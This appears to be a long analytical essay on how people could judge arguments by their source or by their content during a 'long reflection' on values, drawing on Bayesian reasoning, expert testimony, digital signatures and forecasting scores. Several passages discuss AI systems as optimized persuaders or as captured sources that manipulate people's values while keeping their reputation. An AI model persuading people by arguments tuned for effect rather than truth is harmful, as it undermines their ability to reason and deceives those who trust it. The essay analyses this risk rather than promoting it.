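# Judging arguments by who makes them or by what they say, during a long reflection on values

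## Two ways to guard against a persuasive argument

The long reflection is a proposed period, after the most urgent dangers to humanity have passed, in which people would work out what they value before making irreversible choices. They would hear many arguments about right and wrong, some from people or AIs that cared more about winning than about the truth. Listeners could guard against these persuaders by judging who is arguing or by judging the argument itself.

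### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord both wrote or spoke about the long reflection early on, MacAskill in interviews in 2018 and Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, which developed the idea. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements by both. MacAskill points out that Aristotle, though clever and morally serious, defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill thinks people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as abominable, and he would rather people discover these errors before they carry them to other stars. He imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, a short time compared with the billions of years that might follow. In another interview he spoke of a million years.

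Ord's guess is more modest, centuries or more, and he does not think the debate has to finish before anyone acts. People would need to be confident in the broad shape of their goal before each step that might be irreversible, and until then they should lock in as little as possible. It is doubtful that anyone could hold the whole world to this. One reader asked how, short of a totalitarian world government, anyone could stop a single actor from taking such a step alone, and MichaelA conceded that nobody had a detailed answer.

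The value of a long reflection depends on why people change their minds during it. When an interviewer asked Ord whether it might look like politics, he said that political discourse falls far short of what he has in mind, a debate that tracks the truth and ends in a consensus people would still accept a thousand years later. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and he would take a failure to converge as a sign that there may be no fact of the matter. But convergence supports a view only if people reached it by following good reasons. A very effective persuasion campaign could also bring everyone to the same opinion, and the result would look much the same from the outside. Extra time doesn't solve this problem, because the persuaders get it too.

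MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a powerful AI system to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems do moral philosophy and give people arguments, perhaps even new moral experiences, and leave the judgement to the people, at least at first. So under his proposal, AI systems may well write a large share of the arguments that people weigh in a long reflection.

### Checking the source and checking the content

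A mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are worn out and that she should pay for new ones. She can ask whether he has been right before, what her neighbours think of him, and how much he earns from the job. This is a source-based defense, which means deciding how far to believe an argument from who produced it and how reliable they have been. Or she can take off the wheel, measure the pads and compare the figure with the minimum in the manual. This is a content-based defense, which means deciding how far to believe an argument by examining its premises, steps and evidence. The source-based defense takes little effort and needs no knowledge of cars, but it fails if a well-regarded mechanic decides to cheat. The content-based defense takes an afternoon, and it fails if she misreads the gauge.

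Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, drew the same distinction for human communication in general. Epistemic vigilance is their name for a set of mental mechanisms that protect people against misinformation. People need them because speaker and listener want different things. The listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to affect the listener, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. Vigilance is compatible with trust. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement can trust one another not to collide because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

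Vigilance toward the source means judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent, that is, whether she has real information and intends to share it. Both vary with topic and occasion. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Keeping track of such details is hard, and people often fall back on general impressions, which they form very quickly. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed participants photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. The correlation between the hurried and unhurried judgements was 0.73 for trustworthiness, compared with 0.69 for attractiveness, which does depend on appearance. People therefore judge trustworthiness almost at once, but the result gives no reason to think they judge it accurately. In research on lie detection, even trained observers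 do badly at spotting lies from a person's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. A speaker's past accuracy is a more reliable guide, and three-year-olds already use it when they choose whom to believe.

Some messages can be judged on content alone, such as a logical proof, which is believable even from a liar, or a contradiction, which is unbelievable from anyone. Listeners check other messages against what they already believe. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you must give up either your belief about Gil or some of your confidence in Lucy, because medical training takes too long for both to be right. A trusted speaker can therefore overturn a weakly held belief, but listeners may trust a speaker less if she contradicts something they firmly believe.

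This coherence test is limited because nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. According to Sperber and colleagues, listeners compare it only with the few beliefs that come to mind while understanding the message. A speaker who meets resistance can add to those beliefs by reminding the listener of other facts that favour the claim. Most honest argument works this way, but a dishonest persuader can also choose which facts to bring up and persuade the listener without saying anything false.

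### Are people gullible?

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued that people believe what they hear by default and doubt it only afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seemed to confirm this in the early 1990s. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false, and sometimes distracted them while the signal appeared. Participants who missed a "false" signal tended to remember the sentence as true. But people can conclude nothing useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Uri Hasson and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2005 with sentences that would be informative if false, like "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

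Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors in 2010, builds a broader case on such findings in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021). He argues that people reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. In his view, this is why propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups. He adds that many popular false beliefs do little harm because people hold them in a detached way that hardly affects their behaviour.

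The argument helps correct the idea that anyone can talk the public into anything, but it is less reassuring about a long reflection. The failures Mercier lists involve mass persuasion, where one message goes out to millions of different people, so they are weak evidence about a message fitted to a single reader. He allows that earned trust and good arguments can persuade people, but a skilled persuader would try to fake both. People also couldn't hold the conclusions of a long reflection in a detached way, since the point of reflecting is to act on them. And stubbornness is a poor defense for people who suspect that their present values are wrong. An Athenian who shared Aristotle's view of slavery and rejected every argument that clashed with it would have held that view for life.

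### Arguments made to order

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI safety and the methods of philosophy, has described a system that takes a target audience and any conclusion, including a moral one, and "will give you the most convincing arguments for it". Dai wrote that nobody could then join a discussion "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". Object-level values are the particular things a person cares about. Such a system would be a pure case of optimized persuasion, which means producing or selecting messages for their power to change minds, whether or not they are true.

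*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay on how AI might change the balance between persuaders and their audiences, sets this passage beside a reply by a writer called Benquo. Benquo asked whether most people might already be living in such a world. If they are, a readiness to accept arguments as they are presented is "a security vulnerability" and does not make a person more capable. People without trusted filters might then sensibly ignore elaborate arguments altogether and judge whether the speaker seems friendly or hostile by signs of group membership that are hard to fake.

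Dai's system would weaken the usual link between a convincing argument and a true conclusion. Normally a convincing argument is some evidence for its conclusion, because convincing arguments for false claims are harder to find. If a machine can produce an equally convincing argument for the opposite claim on request, an argument's persuasiveness is very little evidence that its conclusion is true. Benquo's listeners have responded with a crude defense, judging arguments by who makes them. This may well protect them from manipulation, but it would also keep a long reflection from starting, since people who listen only to friends will mostly hear what their friends already think.

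Both passages are thought experiments, and Kokotajlo's actual forecast was milder. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defenses to improve too, leaving collective reasoning somewhat worse off. But he thought the tools had plenty of room to improve, because an AI system can learn from millions of conversations, while a human persuader never has the data or time to refine an approach for one kind of listener. Researchers have since begun to measure how much AI systems change people's opinions.

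### Why moral questions are the hard case

A claim is checkable if observation, calculation or proof can settle it in reasonable time. Claims about the state of a brake pad are checkable, and so is a good part of many moral arguments. Aristotle's defense of slavery, as MacAskill reports it, needs a factual premise, that some people can have good things only if others are slaves, and a moral one, that this would justify enslaving them. Machines now provide comforts that once took slaves, which refutes the factual premise. No observation tests the moral premise in the same way, though nearly everyone now rejects it.

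Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, based a worry about AI on this contrast. He argued that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions, and he counted a long reflection among five ways of getting there, all difficult. In the discussion that followed, he pointed out that science and engineering have ground truth, meaning right answers known independently, through experiments or real-world outcomes, against which someone can score a judgement. He saw no counterpart in philosophy. A bad ethical theory can therefore last indefinitely among people it has persuaded, whereas a failed reaction would eventually expose a bad theory in chemistry. This is why he was interested in metaphilosophy, the study of what makes philosophical reasoning work. He hoped that an AI system equipped with a solution to it could tell good arguments from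 merely persuasive ones.

Arguing the matter with Dai, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah largely accepted the point about ground truth but was more hopeful. Humans acquired some philosophical ability without anyone training them for it, and Shah expected AI systems that developed in a similar way to end up with a similar mix of abilities. Dai could not rule this out, but he asked how, without understanding philosophical reasoning, anyone would know whether such a system was helping or misleading them.

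Both defenses are weaker for moral arguments because there is no ground truth to check verdicts against. The mechanic builds a track record because brakes either fail or hold, so the claims can be checked later, but a moral adviser builds no comparable record. The reader who examines moral arguments herself is no better placed, because she never finds out which of her past verdicts were mistakes and so can't learn from them as the driver learns to use her gauge.

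One reply is that people know many things they cannot verify. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives the example that the universe is billions of years old, rather than five minutes old with a false appearance of age. AI systems could perhaps acquire whatever lets humans know such things. He also relays the researcher Carl Shulman's plan to build several AI systems that reason by different rules, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that system the unverifiable questions. Bentham's Bulldog admits that success on the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. Good reasoning about checkable questions may consist largely in fitting simple theories to data, whereas finding moral truth may depend on starting from the right intuitions, which success in physics would not supply.

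### What persuasion and capture put at risk

AI systems may one day reach superpersuasion, persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. Progress toward it could weaken both defenses. The reader who trusts her own examination of an argument is most obviously at risk, because the argument may have been refined against thousands of readers. But such a skilled persuader could also influence a reader's opinion of the source.

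Sources may also change. Suppose the mechanic sells the garage to someone who means to cheat and who keeps the old name over the door. The garage is now a captured source, meaning a trusted person, institution or AI system that has come to serve someone else's aims while keeping its reputation. The driver who relies on the garage's good name will pay for brakes she does not need, while the driver who measures her own pads will avoid this if the gauge is hers and she can read it. How does each defense fare when the captured source is an adviser on what to value, and there is no gauge?

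## When a good argument makes its author irrelevant

A driver who has measured her own brake pads no longer needs to know whether the garage is honest. Whether a reader who has examined an argument can likewise ignore its author depends partly on how often bad arguments fool her. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies this dependence.

### What one convincing argument is worth

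The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

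Here P(evidence | true) means the probability of the evidence given that the claim is true.

Suppose a reader gives each of 100 claims a 20% chance of being true, and hears one argument for each. Arguments for true claims convince her 80% of the time, and arguments for false claims convince her 20% of the time. If 20 of the claims are true, she will on average come to believe 16 of those and 16 of the 80 false ones. So a convincing argument should raise her probability for a claim from 20% to only 50%, even though she judges 80% of the arguments correctly.

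An argument that fails to convince her is evidence too. *Updating on Bad Arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who thought she might hear a good argument and then hears a bad one should lower her belief in the claim. Of the 68 arguments that fail to convince this reader, only 4 are for true claims, so her belief should fall from 20% to about 6%. All these figures assume that nobody has picked the arguments for their effect on her. A persuader who sends only the best of many drafts will convince her of false claims more often, which shrinks the ratio.

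### Screening off

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a listener, Arthur, who hears surprising statements from four people. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each make one about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur gives Barry's a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make one about physics. Arthur gives David's 90% because he explains it in detail, and Ernie's 10% because his explanation is full of leaps of faith. Arthur then learns that Barry and Charles have equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have the same credentials. Yudkowsky thinks Arthur should still find David's statement much more likely than Ernie's, but should now find Barry's only slightly more likely than Charles's.

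He explains the difference with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. This is screening off, in which knowing one fact makes another irrelevant to a question.

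Yudkowsky sees the same kind of chain running from truth to good arguments to expert belief. A true claim tends to have good arguments, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows how good the argument is:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. Suppose also that good arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that an expert believes 95% of the claims with a good argument and 5% of the others. If she learns only that the expert believes the claim, her estimate should rise to about 46%. If she knows that the argument for it is good, her estimate should be 50%, and learning that he agrees shouldn't change it, because he is just as likely to accept a good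 argument for a false claim as for a true one.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the same reasoning, with the words rearranged, would prove that authority screens off evidence. Another replied that experts often change their beliefs because of evidence, but evidence never changes because of what experts believe, so causation runs only one way. The reply works for geologists, but a persuader starts from the conclusion and looks for support, so the argument he presents does depend on what he wants people to believe.

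### Understanding every step, hearing all the evidence

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow the whole argument, because otherwise he hears "just impressive noises". And the argument must contain everything that led its author to the conclusion, including any authorities the author relied on.

Readers often misjudge whether they have understood an argument. Yudkowsky concedes that few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging a step may take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. A commenter describes a high-school student who checks every line of a proof and finds nothing wrong, until a mathematician glances at it and says it is invalid. The student should still probably believe the mathematician. Proofs may even be the easy case, since nonexperts can check them more readily than other arguments. Another commenter suggests that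 much expertise is know-how that people gain through practice, as in mathematics or playing the clarinet, and that ethical judgement may be similar. If so, a moral thinker could not write down all of her reasons.

A 2024 commenter adds that popular cranks exploit listeners who overrate their own understanding. The cranks get more practice in public debate than experts, and many explain themselves better. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and a listener who checks only part of it may miss the flaw. Yudkowsky himself makes an exception for global warming, where so many observations bear on the question that a layperson who tries to weigh them all will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

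The requirement that the reader have all the evidence is even harder to meet. The economist Robin Hanson commented that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people generally rely too much on authority and would do better to rely on argument wherever they can. He also conceded that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that the reader can't make up for this by studying the evidence the authority did use. Suppose the expert in the example has seen counterevidence that leads him to reject half of the false claims he would otherwise have accepted. His agreement now has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it should move the reader from 50% to 67% even though she knows the argument is good.

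Yudkowsky's own example has a further difficulty, because Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials only if he believes Ernie's assurance that he has left nothing out. Studying the argument can't confirm this, since a dishonest persuader can mislead by omission even when every premise is true and every step is valid. Arthur must therefore either trust Ernie on this point or look for any missing evidence himself.

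The arguments still matter. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist with fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. But he was also able to find a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

### When every argument convinces

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is much less confident about relying on arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* he recalls finding *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so dumb. The rebuttals to the rebuttals won him back, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped only after reading other cranks, who traced Noah's flood to different events, including the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.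 Each seemed practically to have proved it. Since they couldn't all be right, Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology tell him.

He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then convincingness is no evidence, and he should stick with his prior, the probability he gave the claim before he heard the argument. This follows from Bayes' rule. If a reader's prior is 20% and 80% of arguments convince her whether or not their conclusions are true, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her probability stays at 20%.

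However, his story supports only the slightly weaker claim that false arguments often convince him, and true ones may convince him more often still. Suppose he is convinced by 80% of arguments for false claims and 95% of arguments for true ones. A convincing argument then has a ratio of just under 1.2 and should move him only from 20% to 23%, which he can safely ignore. But an argument that fails to convince even him is strong evidence against its conclusion, because this happens with 20% of arguments for false claims and only 5% of those for true ones. It should take him down to 6%, just as it did the more careful reader. So gullible people still have a reason to listen. Alexander says that on ancient history he would rather not hear the argument at all, and that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that it was right. His own reasoning doesn't justify that refusal, since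 anyone who keeps a prior of 20% still thinks the claim has one chance in five.

Alexander's way of discovering his own gullibility would also work for moral questions, where there is no ground truth to check against. If five incompatible theories each convince a reader, she knows that at least four are false, even if she doesn't know which. During a long reflection, she could test herself on the best cases for rival accounts of justice. She would learn how easily false arguments convince her, but not how much more easily true ones do. In *The Craft And The Codex*, Alexander recommends fuller practice, looking at many complicated cases and checking back after someone has solved them, but moral philosophy offers few solved cases.

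Sticking with a prior is only as reliable as the prior itself. Alexander got his from archaeologists, so in effect he stopped judging the argument by its content and relied on a trusted source instead. Moral priors come largely from upbringing. A law student who commented on his essay had researched the history of eugenics and found that virtually everyone involved had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld the practice in *Buck v. Bell*, the only justice to dissent was Pierce Butler, a Catholic, who gave no reasons. Perhaps his faith kept him from being persuaded by a strong case for something terrible, but the same resistance to argument would have kept a committed eugenicist from accepting the case against it.

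When convincing arguments are weak evidence, mistaken moral beliefs are harder to correct. Suppose a moral claim is true and someone raised to reject it gives it a 1% chance. With a likelihood ratio of 4, four independent convincing arguments will take her past 70%. With the gullible reader's ratio she needs 27 to reach even odds, and with a ratio of 1 no number is enough. Alexander acknowledges this drawback. He writes that people who never develop this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. He still thinks that nearly everyone, nearly all the time, does better not to adopt a conclusion and live by it just because the argument for it seems good. That may be good advice for ordinary life, but a long reflection exists to find basic errors, and if nearly everyone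 followed the advice, the reflection would depend on the few who did not.

### Weighing the source and the message together

A reader who neither fully trusts a source nor can fully check the argument doesn't have to choose between the two defenses. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use Bayes' rule to combine them. They treat an argument as a report from someone who may or may not be reliable, and average over the two possibilities:

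P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same formula, with "false" in place of "true", gives the other half of the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the reader with the 20% prior thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is honest, in which case her usual figures apply, and a 40% chance that he is a persuader who can convince her of anything 80% of the time. A convincing argument then has an 80% chance of reaching her if the claim is true and a 44% chance if it is false. The ratio is about 1.8, so she should go to 31%, rather than the 50% she would reach if she were sure he was honest. Even if an honest source would always have such an argument for a true claim and never for a false one, she should go only to about 42%, because this source might be dishonest. Hahn and colleagues conclude more generally that a partly reliable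 source can change a belief only so far, however strong the evidence he reports.

Their model fits with screening off, because reliability matters in it only while the reader can't inspect the evidence herself. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) note in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that the source is not obviously relevant when an argument is deductively valid or when its audience can check all the facts. They add that most real arguments fall somewhere between full checking and pure trust.

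Two experiments by Hahn and colleagues suggest that people do combine the two kinds of evidence, if imperfectly. In one, 97 school students rated how convinced someone should be that, say, a drug was safe after hearing that either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The evidence came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the number of experiments and the source affected the ratings, and strong evidence from a good source scored higher than the two separate effects would predict.

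In the other, 120 undergraduates read a recommendation for an energy drink, either from a consumer watchdog or from a junk email, and reported how far it changed their belief that the drink worked. When the recommendation relied on celebrity praise, they trusted the watchdog more. When it quoted precise figures, such as a 6% gain in sprinting speed, the source made no significant difference. This looks like screening off, except that the students could not check the figures, so those who read the junk email were accepting them on trust. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. If the result is real, a persuader can gain some of the credibility of a checked argument just by including numbers.

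What a source says can also change how much a listener trusts the source. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Collins and colleagues explain and test this model. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true and its source has a 60% chance of being reliable. If the source asserts the claim, her belief in it should rise to 50% and her trust in the source should fall to about 38%. If the source had instead asserted something she already thought 80% likely, her trust would have risen to about 71%.

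Collins and colleagues looked for this pattern in people. Participants rated the reliability of a speaker, such as a nurse or a drug addict, before and after hearing the speaker recommend a cough remedy. When the speaker gave the expected advice to drink plenty, ratings rose by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. When the speaker recommended Valium, they fell by about 1.1 points. A replication with new participants confirmed the rise, but the fall was only 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. In a third experiment, people were less convinced by a speaker's claim if the same speaker's previous claim, on a different subject, had been unexpected rather than expected.

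Nobody in these experiments had shown the unexpected claims to be false. In the model, it is reasonable to trust people less when they say surprising things, but this hurts a moral reformer, who loses credibility by stating her conclusion and needs that credibility for her next argument. Collins and colleagues warn that it could also drive groups apart, as each discounts what the other says. A patient persuader can instead gain trust by first agreeing with his audience. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, hearing three assertions that she already thinks 80% likely raises a listener's trust in the speaker from 60% to 86%, although she has checked none of them.

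### What a novice can still judge

People who can't follow the arguments may still have grounds for preferring one expert to another. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no confidence in any opinion of her own on the subject. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments themselves, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

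The experts' arguments can help a novice even when she can't evaluate them. If one expert answers every point and the other repeatedly has no reply, she may infer that the first knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because it rests on how the experts perform and doesn't require her to accept their premises. He warns that quick, smooth delivery is a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. An AI system built to persuade would presumably always have a fluent reply. A novice may also need some expertise to tell a real rebuttal from an empty one.

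Evidence about interests is easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can use this evidence without knowing anything about oncology.

Counting how many experts agree is less reliable than it looks. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann study how reports that fit together raise confidence when they come from independent, partly reliable sources. Goldman gives an example without that independence, in which a guru's blind followers believe whatever he believes, whether it is true or false. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, each follower's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even a thousand followers add no evidence. The same is true of followers who aren't completely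 blind, as long as they are as likely to go along with the guru when he is wrong as when he is right. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of one AI system that endorse the same moral conclusion provide little more evidence than one copy would.

Replying to Goldman in *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general, and he thinks the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic holds for followers who are as likely to repeat the guru's mistakes as his truths. Real followers may be more discerning, and then their agreement is some evidence that he is right.

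Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can't tell whether an expert's answers are right when she gives them, but they can sometimes check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. An expert whose predictions keep proving correct gives novices good reason to trust her on questions they can't yet check. Her moral claims never become checkable in this way, so that kind of trust in them would have to rest on her other predictions.

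## Proving who made an argument and scoring their record

A track record helps a reader only if she knows whose record it is. Anyone can put a respected geologist's name on a message, and AI systems can now imitate the geologist's prose and voice. So before she relies on a source, a reader needs to authenticate the message, which means establishing that it comes from the source it names. Then she needs a fair way to score what that source has said in the past.

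### How a signature ties a message to its author

Most authentication online relies on digital signatures. The signer's software generates two linked long numbers, a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that she gives to everyone. To sign a message, the software computes its hash, a short string of digits that comes out completely different if anyone alters even one letter, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has changed the message since. The method is secure as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

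The calculation connects a message to a key, but a key is only a number. To connect the key to a name, an organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds it and signs a certificate that pairs the two. Web browsers use these certificates to confirm that a customer has reached her bank's site and not a copy. The reader has to trust the authority, so browsers come with a list of authorities that their makers have vetted.

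The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, uses digital signatures to record a file's history. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photographer whose camera records assertions about a picture, such as which device took it. The camera adds hashes that bind the assertions to the image, then signs this bundle, called a Content Credential, and embeds it in the file. If she later edits the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed credential and keeps the old one. The credential for an AI-generated picture can include the prompt.

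Certificates expire and thieves steal keys, so a signature also needs a reliable date. C2PA (2025) describes how a trusted time-stamping service can certify that a file and its credential existed at a given moment, and how the file can carry evidence that the issuer had not revoked the certificate by then. With both pieces of evidence, a reader can still check the signature after the certificate expires. This would matter in a long reflection, where people might weigh an argument centuries after someone signed it. They would also have to be sure that nobody had broken the cryptography in the meantime.

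Arguments usually spread as text, and C2PA added a way to embed credentials in plain text files only in December 2025. The UK government is trying the system on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' October 2026 notice, *Content Credentials*. But the standard is voluntary, and social media platforms often strip out credentials when they resize a picture. C2PA lets publishers store a spare copy of the credentials, which a reader can find through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content. Until most honest authors sign their work, a reader can infer very little from a missing signature.

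### One actor posing as many

A persuader who can't impersonate a trusted source can still pose as many different people, which is called a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent this, because one person can generate any number of keys.

The attack works on readers who count opinions. Suppose a reader gives a moral claim a 20% chance, then reads messages from a hundred strangers who all say they find the argument for it convincing. She treats them as independent and gives each one's agreement a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Together these ratios multiply to nearly 14,000, so she ends up more than 99.9% sure. If one AI system wrote all hundred messages, her confidence should hardly have changed.

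Personhood credentials are a proposed remedy. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a living person who doesn't already have a credential, and gives her exactly one. When she joins a discussion site, her software proves that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also generates a pseudonym that is the same every time she uses that site and different everywhere else. Two sites can't compare their records to find out that she uses both. She also can't open a second account on the same site, so a persuader who wants a hundred accounts there has to find a hundred people to open them.

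Someone who wants extra voices may well find people who will lend him their credentials for money, and a corrupt issuer could give credentials to people who don't exist. A credential also doesn't stop its holder from posting whatever an AI wrote. But it raises the price of each extra voice from almost nothing to the price of a bribe. It helps count people without showing whether they reached their opinions independently, so Goldman's guru could still send a thousand real followers.

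### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't show that a claim is true. C2PA credentials show only that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on an approved list. C2PA explicitly states that they don't judge whether the recorded history is "true", so a false claim with a proper signature passes every check. Sometimes even the record of where a file came from is false. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, displayed an AI-generated image whose valid credential described it as an unedited photograph.

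A signature also doesn't show that the author wrote the message unaided. *Identity Assertion*, a companion specification that lets a named person add her own signature to a file's credential, says the signature generally means that she authorised the work or took an active part in producing it. So a philosopher uses the signature correctly if she asks an AI system for the most convincing essay it can write, reads the result and signs it. She has put her reputation behind the essay, which is worth something. But a reader who trusts her because she is careful and fair-minded may be reading an argument that a machine optimised for persuasion.

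A signature also doesn't show that the author acted freely. It passes the same check if someone threatened her, if her employer told her what to sign, if a thief has her key and she hasn't noticed yet, or if she has changed sides, as trusted sources sometimes do. Authentication keeps out impostors who don't have the key, but the reader still has to find out how reliable the named author is.

### Scoring what a source has said

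The usual way to score probabilistic claims is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The source gives each claim a probability, and once the answer is known, the scorer counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

penalty for a claim = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average penalty, and lower is better. Calibration Ledger, a site that publicly logs one forecaster's predictions, uses this score and time-stamps every forecast before the answer is known, so that he can't quietly revise it.

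Suppose two advisers, Ann and Ben, judge the same ten claims, of which five turn out to be true. They sort the claims the same way and get two wrong, but Ann gives each claim a probability of 80% or 20%, while Ben is always certain.

| Claims | Outcome | Ann's probability | Ann's penalty for each | Ben's probability | Ben's penalty for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | true | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
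| 1 | false | 80% | 0.64 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | true | 20% | 0.64 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | false | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.20 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so both advisers know something, and Ann does better because she admits her uncertainty. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

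Uncertainty measures how hard the claims were to guess, and is 0.25 for both advisers. Resolution measures how well an adviser separates true claims from false ones, and is 0.09 for both. Reliability measures how far an adviser's stated probabilities are from how often the claims came true. It is 0 for Ann and 0.04 for Ben, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

A reader who sees only the two totals will prefer Ann, but one who sees the full records can learn as much from Ben. Both advisers favoured four of the five true claims and one of the five false ones, so an endorsement from either has a likelihood ratio of 4. The reader only has to treat Ben's certainty as 80% confidence.

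Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because a source that answers only easy questions will have a nearly perfect record. Even when the questions are equally hard, it takes many answers to tell two good sources apart. If one source is right 80% of the time and another 70%, and they make separate claims, you would need about 290 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

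AI systems can now earn very good forecasting records. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so that nobody could know the answers in advance. At that time, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language models. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human figures came from a single round in 2024. The institute had already listed this as a caveat and planned a new human round for the autumn. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat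 the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions.

A good score may still come from copying. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster sees the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August 11. Among those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it once he allowed for the number of comparisons. A system that repeated the price would have had an excellent record. That record would be evidence about how well the system answers questions that have a market price, but the system would have nothing reliable to copy on a moral question.

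### Tracking reliability and tracing claims

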